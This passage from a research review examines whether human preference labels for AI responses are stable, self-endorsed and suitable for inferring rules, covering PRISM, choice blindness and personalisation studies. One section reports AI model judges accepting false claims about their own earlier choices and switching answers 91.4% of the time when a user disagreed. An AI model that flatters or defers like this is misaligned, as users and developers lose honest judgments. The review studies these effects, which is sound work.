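| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.93 |

People's stated priorities failed to match their ratings only under the crudest of the three measures, which suggests that people had some idea of what they liked. Those who put factuality relatively high on the sliders gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found factual, even though they never saw those other people's views.

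Across the 21 models, the seven reputations had an average correlation of 0.92, so a model known for being factual was usually known for being helpful and fluent too. The reputations could therefore all be measuring general quality. When Chen and colleagues removed the part that the seven had in common, a smaller relationship remained (0.29). When they deliberately mismatched the pairs, so that a person's interest in one attribute was paired with a model's reputation for another, the average relationship fell to about zero. In an analysis with all three measures together, the relationship was strongest for helpfulness and fluency and too weak to detect for creativity and values.

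Reputations may have done better than text features because they were more reliable measures, whether or not they were closer to what participants meant by "factual". A reputation averages the views of many people, so it probably contains less random error than a count of capitalised words, and random error weakens any relationship. The weighted mix was also a poor measure, barely predicting how people in the other half perceived the answers. Neither explanation implies a failing in the participants, so the near-zero result for text features is weak evidence of ignorance. A program that shows a rater a rule built on such features could easily be wrong about what the rater values.

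### Asking about length itself

None of this shows whether people know how much they reward length, since length had no slider. Some participants mentioned it in the comments they could write after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used text-matching rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. Each participant's score was the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones.

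These requests did track the ratings. A score one standard deviation further towards "shorter" went with a length weight 0.78 points lower. This held when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining ratings they had already given. The relative priorities people set on the seven sliders added no detectable information about the length weight.

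However, the fitted line predicts that a participant who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would still rate an answer about 2 points higher if it were one standard deviation longer. Such participants resemble the invented rater, who says length should not count but still rewards it. The estimate is rough because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader would have found, and because requests for longer answers were much more common and may account for much of the pattern. Comments also showed no detectable relationship with the length weight in the same conversation, possibly because people wrote them after the whole exchange, while the ratings concerned only the opening answers.

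To explain their choices, participants also scored how much each attribute had mattered. These scores were closely associated with how they perceived the answer on the same attribute (a standardised association of 0.55) and almost unrelated to length (0.03). Participants reported both their reasons and their perceptions in the same sitting, after choosing, which probably inflates the match. People can also give reasons for choices they never made.

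Still, the pattern suggests how both readings could be partly true. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be accurately reporting an impression without knowing that length helped create it. Both "prefers informative answers" and "prefers longer answers" would then describe the rater. Most raters would presumably endorse the first rule and reject the second, though the two conflict only when the longer answer is not the more informative one.

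### Rules for one person

Participants differed in how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues estimate an average weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

Each person's own weights are hard to estimate. The researchers split each person's conversations into random halves, estimated the weights separately in each half, and found an average correlation of 0.02 between the two sets of estimates. In simulations where people differed in length weight as much as the estimate implies, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. So people can differ even when the six or so conversations that a typical participant held barely show it. If a program told one of these participants that they reward length more than most people do, they would have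 good reason to doubt it.

Personal information also did little to predict held-out ratings. A model trained on everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding written comments on matters such as length gave the largest gain from personal information, 0.13 percentage points. The sliders produced no detectable gain. A more flexible model of the whole group, still without personal information, gained 1.11 points.

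Weights learned from a person's own ratings in other conversations didn't improve the ordering either (−0.02 points), so this result doesn't show that self-reports in particular are at fault. With so few conversations, the learned weights worked little better than the weights people stated.

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices per person and report that these predicted further choices much better than survey answers did. They surveyed 60 readers about their habits and tastes, then had each choose between two short literary passages 100 times. A model trained on one reader's choices correctly predicted about 75.8% of that reader's held-out choices. Methods that used the survey answers predicted between about 50% and 63%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have missed what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few, or that stated tastes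 may contradict actual choices.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers scored their best model after each of ten passes through the training data, on only ten test pairs at a time, and kept the highest score. If they had tossed coins instead, the best of ten independent rounds would average 74%, although successive versions of one model are far more alike than rounds of coin tosses. A simpler regression on each reader's own choices, without this selection, reached about 62%. OpenAI's o4-mini got 61% from the survey answers alone. It got the same score from a written profile that another model had inferred from 90 of the reader's choices, which is the kind of description one could show to a rater. Some of that 61% may reflect general knowledge of what readers like.

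### Standing by one's own words

Kirk and colleagues tested personalised models on the people they were personalised for. Two years after PRISM, 530 participants came back and talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They picked a favourite after seeing one answer from each.

| Model | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings, with a component for the individual | 31.8% |
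| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Generic, with a written profile of the participant in its instructions | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from other people's ratings, which fits what Chen and colleagues found in the original data.

Participants also reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Almost half edited it, mostly lightly. This comes close to endorsement because people accepted a written standard for AI responses, but they had written that standard themselves, and it was not inferred from their choices.

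People stood by their written preferences, but the model with a written profile did worse than the one without. This doesn't mean they disliked what they endorsed, because some profiles contained only demographic facts, and the model with a profile wrote shorter answers, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the generic model. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile's disadvantage in picks and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

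Participants also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers, even with length held equal. Hardly anyone would endorse the rule "prefers flattery", but Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants about it. They did ask which sources of information people would accept for personalising a model. Methods that use people's explicit judgments or stated preferences averaged 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. A rule extracted from labels falls between these two kinds of method, since the rater gave the labels knowingly but never stated the rule.

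## Whether labels hold steady when repeated or secretly swapped

The PRISM participants who returned after two years mostly still agreed with what they had written about how an AI should behave. Individual labels may be less stable. If a rater would pick the other answer tomorrow, today's label may not reflect any preference the rater could endorse, and a rule fitted to such labels may reflect little more than what the rater happened to notice that day.

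Researchers have tested whether labels hold steady by asking people the same question again and by telling them they chose an option they had rejected. People change their answers fairly often on close calls, and they rarely object to the swapped choice. Both results make a rater's "yes" to an inferred rule harder to interpret, though neither shows that raters have no preferences.

### The same question on another day

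Suppose a doctor says one day that hospitals should share resources equally, and the next day that resources should go wherever they treat the most patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) argue that if nothing relevant has changed, we can't tell which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, they did so 1% of the time or less in the larger of the two studies. People in that study also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of cases, so few of the inconsistent answers were misclicks.

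*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of the same kind on AI responses. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, and one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the remaining cases may be ties rather than reversals, since participants could also answer "about the same".

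People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose which one they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then scored the same pairs again after a delay. They repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Repeating an exact score is harder than picking the same side twice, but 24 judgments is a very small sample.

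Agreement of 68% could mean two quite different things. If a rater has a fixed chance p of picking answer A each time they see a pair, the chance of making the same pick twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the result fits raters who lean 80–20 on every pair. It fits equally well with raters who have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64%, because coin tosses match half the time (0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68). Every label is some evidence of what the rater likes in the first case, but most labels are random in the second.

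### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to tell these cases apart, and they place labels on a spectrum by how much each reveals about a person's values. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers people give because someone asked, with no opinion behind them. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones people form on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. They carry some information, but a different wording or context can change them. Genuine preferences, at the other end, remain stable across time and wording. Ghafouri and colleagues treat misread scales and similar errors separately, as measurement artifacts.

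To apply this scheme, they searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same answer to the same request more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced one time and evasive the next.

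The classification depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content, because they called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a preference anyone might have about it. But PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side, so the same greeting could have looked worse next to a warmer one. The researchers also selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

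Ghafouri and colleagues looked for effects of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. About 17% of the time, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for those two prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have affected the group as well.

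### What the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

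The flipped classifications come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters flipped 17 prompts and panels of only inconsistent raters flipped 11. The 18.6% may combine the two counts, in which case removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of prompts. A panel of five can also reach either result on a close case, so some prompts might flip when panels are drawn from any random half of the raters.

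The filter compared the spread of a rater's scores within a harm theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. It didn't use repeated questions. A rater whose scores varied a lot within themes counted as inconsistent. This assumes that prompts on the same theme deserve similar scores, which is doubtful. A rater who sees little harm in a question about avoiding self-injury and great harm in a request for methods would look inconsistent, unlike one who gives 90 to every mention of self-injury.

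The less consistent raters also tended to see less harm overall (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results, but filtering out inconsistent raters could equally remove people who draw finer distinctions or have more permissive views. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Defending a choice one did not make

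Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of one's choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the method with photographs of faces. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that were true only of the face in their hand.

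Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral attitudes. They asked 160 people in a park to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements, and a hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two of them. Participants read the reversed statements aloud and explained their answers. Participants caught 34% of reversed general principles on the spot and 49% of reversed positions on current issues. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants. Even when people had marked the extreme end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked.

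*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed only one of the two responses, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

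The justifications are more informative than the 91%. Language models sorted them by content, with manual checks.

| Content of the justification | Number of 200 |
|---|---|
| Says that the response shown is not the one chosen | 18 |
| Fits the response originally chosen | 69 |
| Fits the swapped response | 42 |
| Too vague to match either | 71 |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the response that participants had not chosen. In one, a participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" for a claim that appeared only in that answer. But in 69 cases, people gave reasons that fit their real choice, perhaps because they were writing from memory and barely looked at the page. Another 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were vague enough to fit almost any response.

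Some participants also noticed more than they said. Eleven objected to at least one swap, and another nine objected to none but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found much more of this hidden awareness. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs, and a computer swapped eight of their choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately but later picked out 84% from a sheet of all the pairs. Their pupils widened at swaps they hadn't reported, as pupils do when people are surprised.

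Ten of the 41 had reported nothing during the experiment. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the swapped picture anyway. Photographs shown for five seconds are probably easier to remember than two paragraphs of unfamiliar text, so Wu's participants may really have missed more swaps.

Wu considers this distinction immaterial for RLHF, because a rater who notices a swap and stays silent leaves the same wrong label as one who doesn't notice. But nobody swaps the responses in ordinary labelling, and the recorded label is the one the rater gave, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The distinction matters more for endorsement, because a rater who accepts a false description out of politeness may still know what they prefer, and a developer could get a more honest answer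 by making it easier to object.

### Model judges and corrupted reward models

Replacing people with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between responses, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. With their original reasoning still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models could reread that reasoning, which is more like checking notes than introspection. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

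In a separate test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4%. This shows deference to the user's opinion rather than confusion about the earlier choice.

Wu also randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the result. In the smaller of two models, flipping 30% of labels lowered held-out accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. But flipping about 16% halved the average margin by which that model scored the preferred response above the other. In the larger model, the margin halved when about 33% were flipped.

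The Bradley–Terry formula explains how both can happen. The invented rater picked the longer, more accurate answer in 90% of the easy pairs, which gave it a lead of 2.20 points. If someone flips 20% of those labels at random, the share falls to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

and the lead falls to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. The lead has more than halved, but the same answer still wins, so a count of correct predictions barely registers the damage.

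To test whether the damage mattered in use, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used a reward model to pick the best. When half of the reward model's training labels were flipped, its picks were no better than random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. The scores the corrupted model gave its own picks still rose as the number of answers increased.

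Flipping labels also made the reward models favour length more. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% flipped. Flipping half the labels at random removes all information about what raters prefer, but the model trained on them still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). So a rater who rejects "prefers longer answers" could be right even if a reward model trained on their labels favours length.

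### Showing raters false rules

People will sincerely defend choices and principles that aren't theirs, so their agreement with an inferred rule is weak evidence unless the developer knows how often they would agree with a false one. Suppose raters see equal numbers of real and false rules and accept 80% of the real ones. If they also accept 70% of the false ones, an accepted rule has a 53% chance of being real (0.8/1.5). If they accept 20% of the false ones, the chance is 80% (0.8/1.0).

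The choice of false rules depends on whether the developer wants to test recognition or approval. Rules inferred from other raters can test recognition, much as the doctor studies used colleagues' policies, but they can't test approval, because a rater may sincerely approve of a rule that their labels don't follow. To test approval, the developer could state the same rule in opposite directions on different days. A rater who accepts both "between equally accurate answers, the longer is better" and "between equally accurate answers, the shorter is better" hasn't committed to either. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a similar check for the principles in AI constitutions, since people readily agree with abstract principles they have never seriously considered.

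Showing raters false rules could change what they like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in choice blindness experiments have shown a stronger liking for the swapped option immediately afterwards. It would be safer to collect all the labels first and tell raters at the end which rules were false.

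None of these experiments gave people a false summary of their own labels, and people may be harder to fool about a pattern across many choices than about one choice between two unfamiliar texts. Patterns can also be steadier than the labels behind them. If the invented rater had a 65% chance of picking the longer answer in each of the 40 conflicting pairs, about 18 labels would change in a second round. The longer answer would still win about 26 times, so the labels would still support the same rule.

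Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through at least three sessions of choosing which patient should get a kidney, and fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. People who changed their answers more often tended to have less stable models. But 55 people had less stable answers than the median and more stable models than the median, while 49 showed the reverse. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them.

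Asking about a rule can also change a person's view of it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which two people, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. A rater who sees an inferred rule might likewise form an opinion about it on the spot. The developer would have to ask again on another day to find out whether that opinion lasts.

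## Choosing between a rule one wrote and a model of one's choices

Raters who dislike an inferred rule can offer an alternative only if someone asks them to write one. Researchers in two studies built one model from a person's choices and another from the same person's account of what should count. In a study of food donations, most people said the model built from their choices represented them better. In a study of lotteries, an AI agent that had seen people's choices predicted their later choices slightly better than one that had read their instructions. Both results favor the model based on choices, but the first measures whether people thought a model represented them, while the second measures predictive accuracy.

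### Model X and Model Y

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff decided by hand where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly without sending volunteers on long drives. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers design it. Each person would get a model that ranked the possible recipients of a donation, and the algorithm would combine these rankings as votes.

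Participants started by answering 40–50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. Software generated the organisations at random from factors such as travel time, number of clients, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. It then fitted a weight β to each factor:

μ(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

P(participant picks A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / (σ√2))

Here μ(x) is how much good the participant typically thinks a donation to organisation x would do, and σ is the size of the random error in each judgment. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic function that the Bradley–Terry model uses in its place.

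In another session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand. They assigned points to the factors, and the organisation with the most points would get the food. They then tried the rule on three to five pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen people later answered another 50–100 questions to retrain their learned model.

To compare the two models, Lee and colleagues had participants judge 50 pairs that had not been used in training. The researchers labeled the models "Model X" and "Model Y", put their scores on a common scale, drew both as the same kind of graph and presented both as the participant's own creation. A researcher told each participant how often each model agreed with their 50 answers, and together they reviewed every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then chose the model that best represented their thinking, and the researcher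 revealed which model was which only after that choice.

Of the 15 people who reached this step, 10 chose the learned model and 5 chose the rule they had written. This is weak evidence of a general preference, since 15 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

Accuracy figures exist for 14 of the 15 participants. The learned model matched more of the participant's fresh answers than the written rule did for ten people, fewer for three, and the same number for one. On average, the learned models matched 83% of these answers and the written rules 78%. Participants saw their own figures before choosing, so some may simply have picked the option with the higher score.

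### Reasons for rejecting the more accurate model

Nearly all the participants said they cared most about how closely a model represented their beliefs. Four of the five who chose their own rule said it was better at weighing the factors they cared about and leaving out the rest. The learned models had picked up patterns these participants disagreed with, such as always scoring bigger organisations higher. Their objection is very close to a rater rejecting "prefers longer answers", except that these participants already had an alternative and had seen what each model would do in particular cases.

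The fifth, R2, ran a shelter and food pantry. His learned model matched 45 of his 50 answers (90%), and his written rule matched 38 (76%). He still chose the written rule, because he trusted the process of thinking a rule through and did not trust his pairwise answers or a model built from them. He thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

The 90% figure was unlikely to persuade R2, because it measures agreement with the answers he distrusted. His choice was also informed, since the session included the 12 pairs on which his rule and his answers disagreed. R2 is probably the clearest example so far of someone refusing to endorse a model that predicts their choices well.

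F3, by contrast, chose the learned model over the rule she wrote, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She worked for the charity, and the pairwise questions made her think of day-to-day problems such as how far a volunteer would have to drive. When she wrote her rule, she thought about ideal matching and favoured fairness, emphasising income and poverty. The learned model matched 92% of her answers and the written rule 86%. She still liked the written rule as a way of pushing herself beyond operational thinking.

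So people don't necessarily endorse the principles they write down, but F3's choice is hard to interpret. She may have decided that her written rule was naive. Or she may have recognised her working habits in the learned model while still thinking the written rule described a better charity, in which case she chose the one that resembled her decisions rather than the one she endorsed.

F3's choice may also have depended on an assumption about the volunteers. Staff at the charity commonly expected volunteers to put travel time first. When another employee, F2, saw that the volunteers' models gave travel time less weight than she had expected, she began to question how much weight she gave it herself. F3 had to choose between her own models before seeing the volunteers' models.

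Lee and colleagues suspect that writing a scoring rule and answering pairwise questions brought different beliefs to mind. Many participants found the pairwise questions emotional because they pictured real organisations, and one volunteer called writing a rule "robotic". If Lee and colleagues are right, the written rule and the learned model reflect different beliefs rather than one fixed preference, so comparing their accuracy misses part of the difference between them.

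### Which model came last

Many participants retrained the learned model after writing their rule, so it reflected their most recent thinking. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason many of them chose it.

The retraining also mixed evidence from written rules with evidence from choices. One volunteer, V1, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing a rule, V1 decided that size should not matter, then answered the new pairs partly to test that principle. V1's rule had therefore already shaped the answers used to train the final learned model. When people like V1 choose the learned model, this does not show that they prefer unreflective choices to principles.

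The learned models' scores also changed linearly with each factor, while many written rules used steps, such as giving points only above some poverty rate. Some participants said they valued the learned model's linearity or its finer balance between factors. They could have agreed with everything in their own rule and still preferred a smoother version.

A repeat of the study could separate these explanations by having half the participants write their rule last. It could also offer a third model, fitted only to the original 40–50 answers. If participants rejected that model but accepted the retrained one, writing the rule probably improved their labels.

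### Instructions and choices in the lottery experiment

The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang has a larger sample and a simpler comparison. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices in further lotteries, once from the 13 choices and once from the instructions. Participants knew that Claude's decisions would affect their payment, so vague instructions could leave them with a lottery they liked less.

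| Information about the participant | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Instructions the participant wrote | 71% |
| 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically clear but small. Compared with knowing nothing about the person, instructions raised the agent's score by 6 points and choices raised it by 9. Results also varied a lot between participants. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

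Two choices were enough for the agent to perform as well as it did with the instructions, if they came from the hard questions or from questions designed to expose violations of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. With two easy choices, the agent reached only 68%. Further choices helped, but by less and less. This suggests that a developer can guide an agent as well with a couple of well-chosen comparisons as with a paragraph of instructions, at least when the options are as simple as lotteries.

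Claude's descriptions, which are rules inferred from participants' choices, predicted almost as well as the choices themselves (73% versus 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant). Ellis and Huang conclude that people mainly had trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's descriptions used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often, while participants were more likely to write "highest" and "chance". Claude's descriptions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters to the participants' 239.

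But a good description of participants' choices doesn't show that they knew they were choosing that way. Someone who writes "go for the highest chance of winning" may lack the words for a more precise rule, or may believe that this is how they choose. Showing people Claude's description and asking whether it was right would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Asking whether an agent should follow the description would also have tested whether they endorsed it.

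Participants had to decide which agent should choose for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the agent given their instructions expected it to predict better, but on average it predicted worse for them. Those who picked the agent given their choices were right on average that it was better, but they greatly overestimated its lead.

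An average difference of three points is hard to guess, so these wrong expectations are weak evidence of poor self-knowledge. Delegating is also not the same as endorsing, since someone can give a task to the agent that will best copy their habits without thinking those habits are good.

Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar overall results, but descriptions written by GPT-5.4 led to only 71% accuracy, no better than the participants' own instructions. When GPT-5.4 used Claude's descriptions instead, it reached 74%. The weakness was in GPT-5.4's summaries of the choices, so whether an inferred rule leads to higher accuracy than a person's own statement can depend on which model writes the rule.

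The models also differed when they had both the choices and the instructions and these favored different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that. When a user gives an agent both kinds of information, the agent already has some policy for resolving conflicts between them, whether or not anyone chose it.

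### Later choices as the standard

Ellis and Huang count an agent as better if it predicts more of a person's later choices. That makes sense if the agent is meant to choose as the person would have. But predictive accuracy does not show which source better captures what the person would endorse, because a model scores better for learning a habit that appears in both the earlier and the later choices, even if the person would not endorse that habit.

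Suppose that on a share q of pairs, habit leads someone to a choice they would reject on reflection. Ignoring all other errors, the best possible scores are

rule that states the person's considered view: 1 − q

model that has also learned the habit: 1

R2's written rule scored 76%, missing 12 of the 50 pairs. That score can't show whether the rule stated his considered view perfectly and he chose out of habit in those 12 pairs, or whether he forgot to include something he cares about in the rule.

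Correcting the labels can change which rule fits them better, even if the rules stay the same. "Prefer the longer" fits 80 of the invented rater's 100 labels, and "prefer the more accurate" fits 68. If the rater saw a fact-check and reversed all 26 picks of a longer, less accurate answer, the accuracy rule would fit 94 labels and the length rule 54.

The same problem affects *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026). Fifty people made 750 comparisons between email scenarios, each time picking the one in which they would rather have AI help with drafting. They ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but it had almost no relationship with their picks, which depended mostly on how much effort the email would take to write. Weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of picks, equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights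 based on the picks predicted 61.3%.

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour rather than surveys. However, people ranked effort almost as high as urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, where 1 is the top), so the reversal is smaller than it sounds. Lai and colleagues also used all 750 comparisons to measure how strongly each factor influenced picks, so the behavioural weights may have had the further advantage of being tested on the data used to estimate them. The picks were themselves answers to hypothetical questions. Someone who says urgency should matter could be wrong about what drove their picks and still want a writing assistant to step in when a deadline is close.

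This way of scoring gives models of choices an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee them the best score. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments. Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and these labels served as the test. They then had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling more examples, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to a language model.

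The three kinds of filter were about equally accurate. Those based on written descriptions did best on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a filter catches unwanted comments without removing wanted ones. They scored 0.141 higher than the filters trained on labels, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. A language model has already learned much of what people mean by a threat or an insult, so a short description can give it more information than a few minutes of labelling can give a simpler program.

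Wang and colleagues had also told participants to label the test items consistently and to revise earlier labels if their criteria changed. The filters therefore had to match judgments that people had had a chance to reconsider, which is a fairer standard for a written rule than first reactions. Even so, participants did not clearly prefer any one method. They found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive but hard to define, and descriptions easiest when they knew in general terms what they wanted to remove.

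### Asking people which model represents them

Lee and colleagues avoided the built-in advantage by letting participants decide which model was better. R2 could reject a model with 90% accuracy without the procedure counting his choice as a mistake. The model he chose was also to vote on donations on his behalf, so his choice was closer to approval than a self-description would have been.

A person's verdict can also be wrong. In the choice blindness experiments, people accepted false descriptions of themselves, and Lee and colleagues did not test how often participants would choose someone else's model. In some cases the two models were also about equally accurate. One food pantry worker's models matched 94% and 92% of the fresh answers. Boerstler and colleagues note that different models can make the same predictions. When two models agree on nearly every case, a preference between them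 may largely reflect how their graphs look.

A method can also be designed to favor what people say over what they choose. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes AI systems that estimate people's values from their choices and the reasons they give. When the two conflict, its methods give priority to the values in the reasons. By that standard, F3's written concern for poverty could have outranked the travel times she decided on after seeing both. In the paper, however, a conflict is also a reason to investigate, because the software may have misread someone's reasons or the person may really be inconsistent. Its procedure picks out the people whose choices and reasons differ most and gets the correct interpretation of what they wrote.

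A developer could apply the same idea to labels by asking a rater to rejudge the pairs on which their written rule and learned model disagree. The rater would have more time and a fact-check, and would not see what either one predicted. The reconsidered labels could serve as the test of the rule and the model. Lee and colleagues went through such pairs with their participants but did not report how many answers people would have taken back.

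The test would still miss some principles. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) show mathematically that pairwise choices can reveal nothing about priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions, such as equal treatment. Whether one more donation to a particular pantry is fair depends on where all the others went. WeBuildAI partly dealt with this by telling participants how many donations each organisation had recently received. Raters of AI responses usually get no such history. A rater who wants an AI system to be equally critical of every political party can't tell which of two answers about one party meets that standard, so the label can't reveal the principle. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices.

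## Accepting, deleting and correcting inferred preferences

In the food-donation study, people had to choose a whole model, even if they objected to only one of its weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a program that breaks a model into short statements and lets the person delete the ones that seem wrong. They tested it on 899 people. Of the experiments on inferred preferences, theirs comes closest to asking raters whether they accept inferred rules, although the choices concerned moral dilemmas and films.

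In research on social bias, people judged the same ratings differently depending on whether they thought the ratings were their own or an algorithm's. Whether a rater rejects an inferred rule may therefore depend partly on how the developer introduces it.

### Where the statements come from

The program needs a list of qualities that people might care about before it can describe anyone's taste. The researchers got this list from a language model, Qwen3-32B. They gave it 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different, and had it write five reasons for preferring each option, about 1,000 in all. The reasons had to be general, such as a liking for slow-building tension, and could not mention a particular film.

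The model then merged the reasons into about 50 themes and turned the themes into named dimensions. The researchers kept ten dimensions for dilemmas and ten for films. Each dimension has a low end and a high end. For emotional depth in films, the model gave *Meet the Spartans* as an example of the low end and *The Color Purple* as an example of the high end.

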